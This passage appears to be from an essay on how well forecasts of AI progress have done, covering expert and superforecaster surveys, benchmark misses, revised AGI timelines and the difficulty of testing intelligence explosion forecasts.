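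Company staff sometimes make claims that don't help their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the signatories based their request partly on the claim that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. They are unlikely to have made such a request to attract investors. But they were self-selected, and the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

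### How forecasts have done so far

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have often been too cautious. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 round on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because 33% was five problems out of 15, as a reader pointed out in a comment.

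The next spring, experts on the panel predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May. In the same survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed.

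Another group, who answered a survey about AI in 2025, did better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI found that respondents with early and late dates had been about equally accurate about 2025, so those results don't show whose long-range forecasts are better.

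Individual forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, Erdil and a colleague expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. If that is roughly the same as full automation, Erdil's date moved about 15 years earlier over the next 19 months. Other forecasts have been too early, such as Good's, which had an ultraintelligent machine arriving decades ago.

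All these results are about tasks, benchmarks or dates. Nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has happened, and skill at predicting next year's test scores may not apply to them. Even the first test of an explosion forecast will settle little. Erdil gave an 80% chance that 2028 would end without an explosion, and Kokotajlo gave a little under 50%. If none has happened by then, someone who had trusted them equally should favour Erdil's view by only about 62% to 38%.
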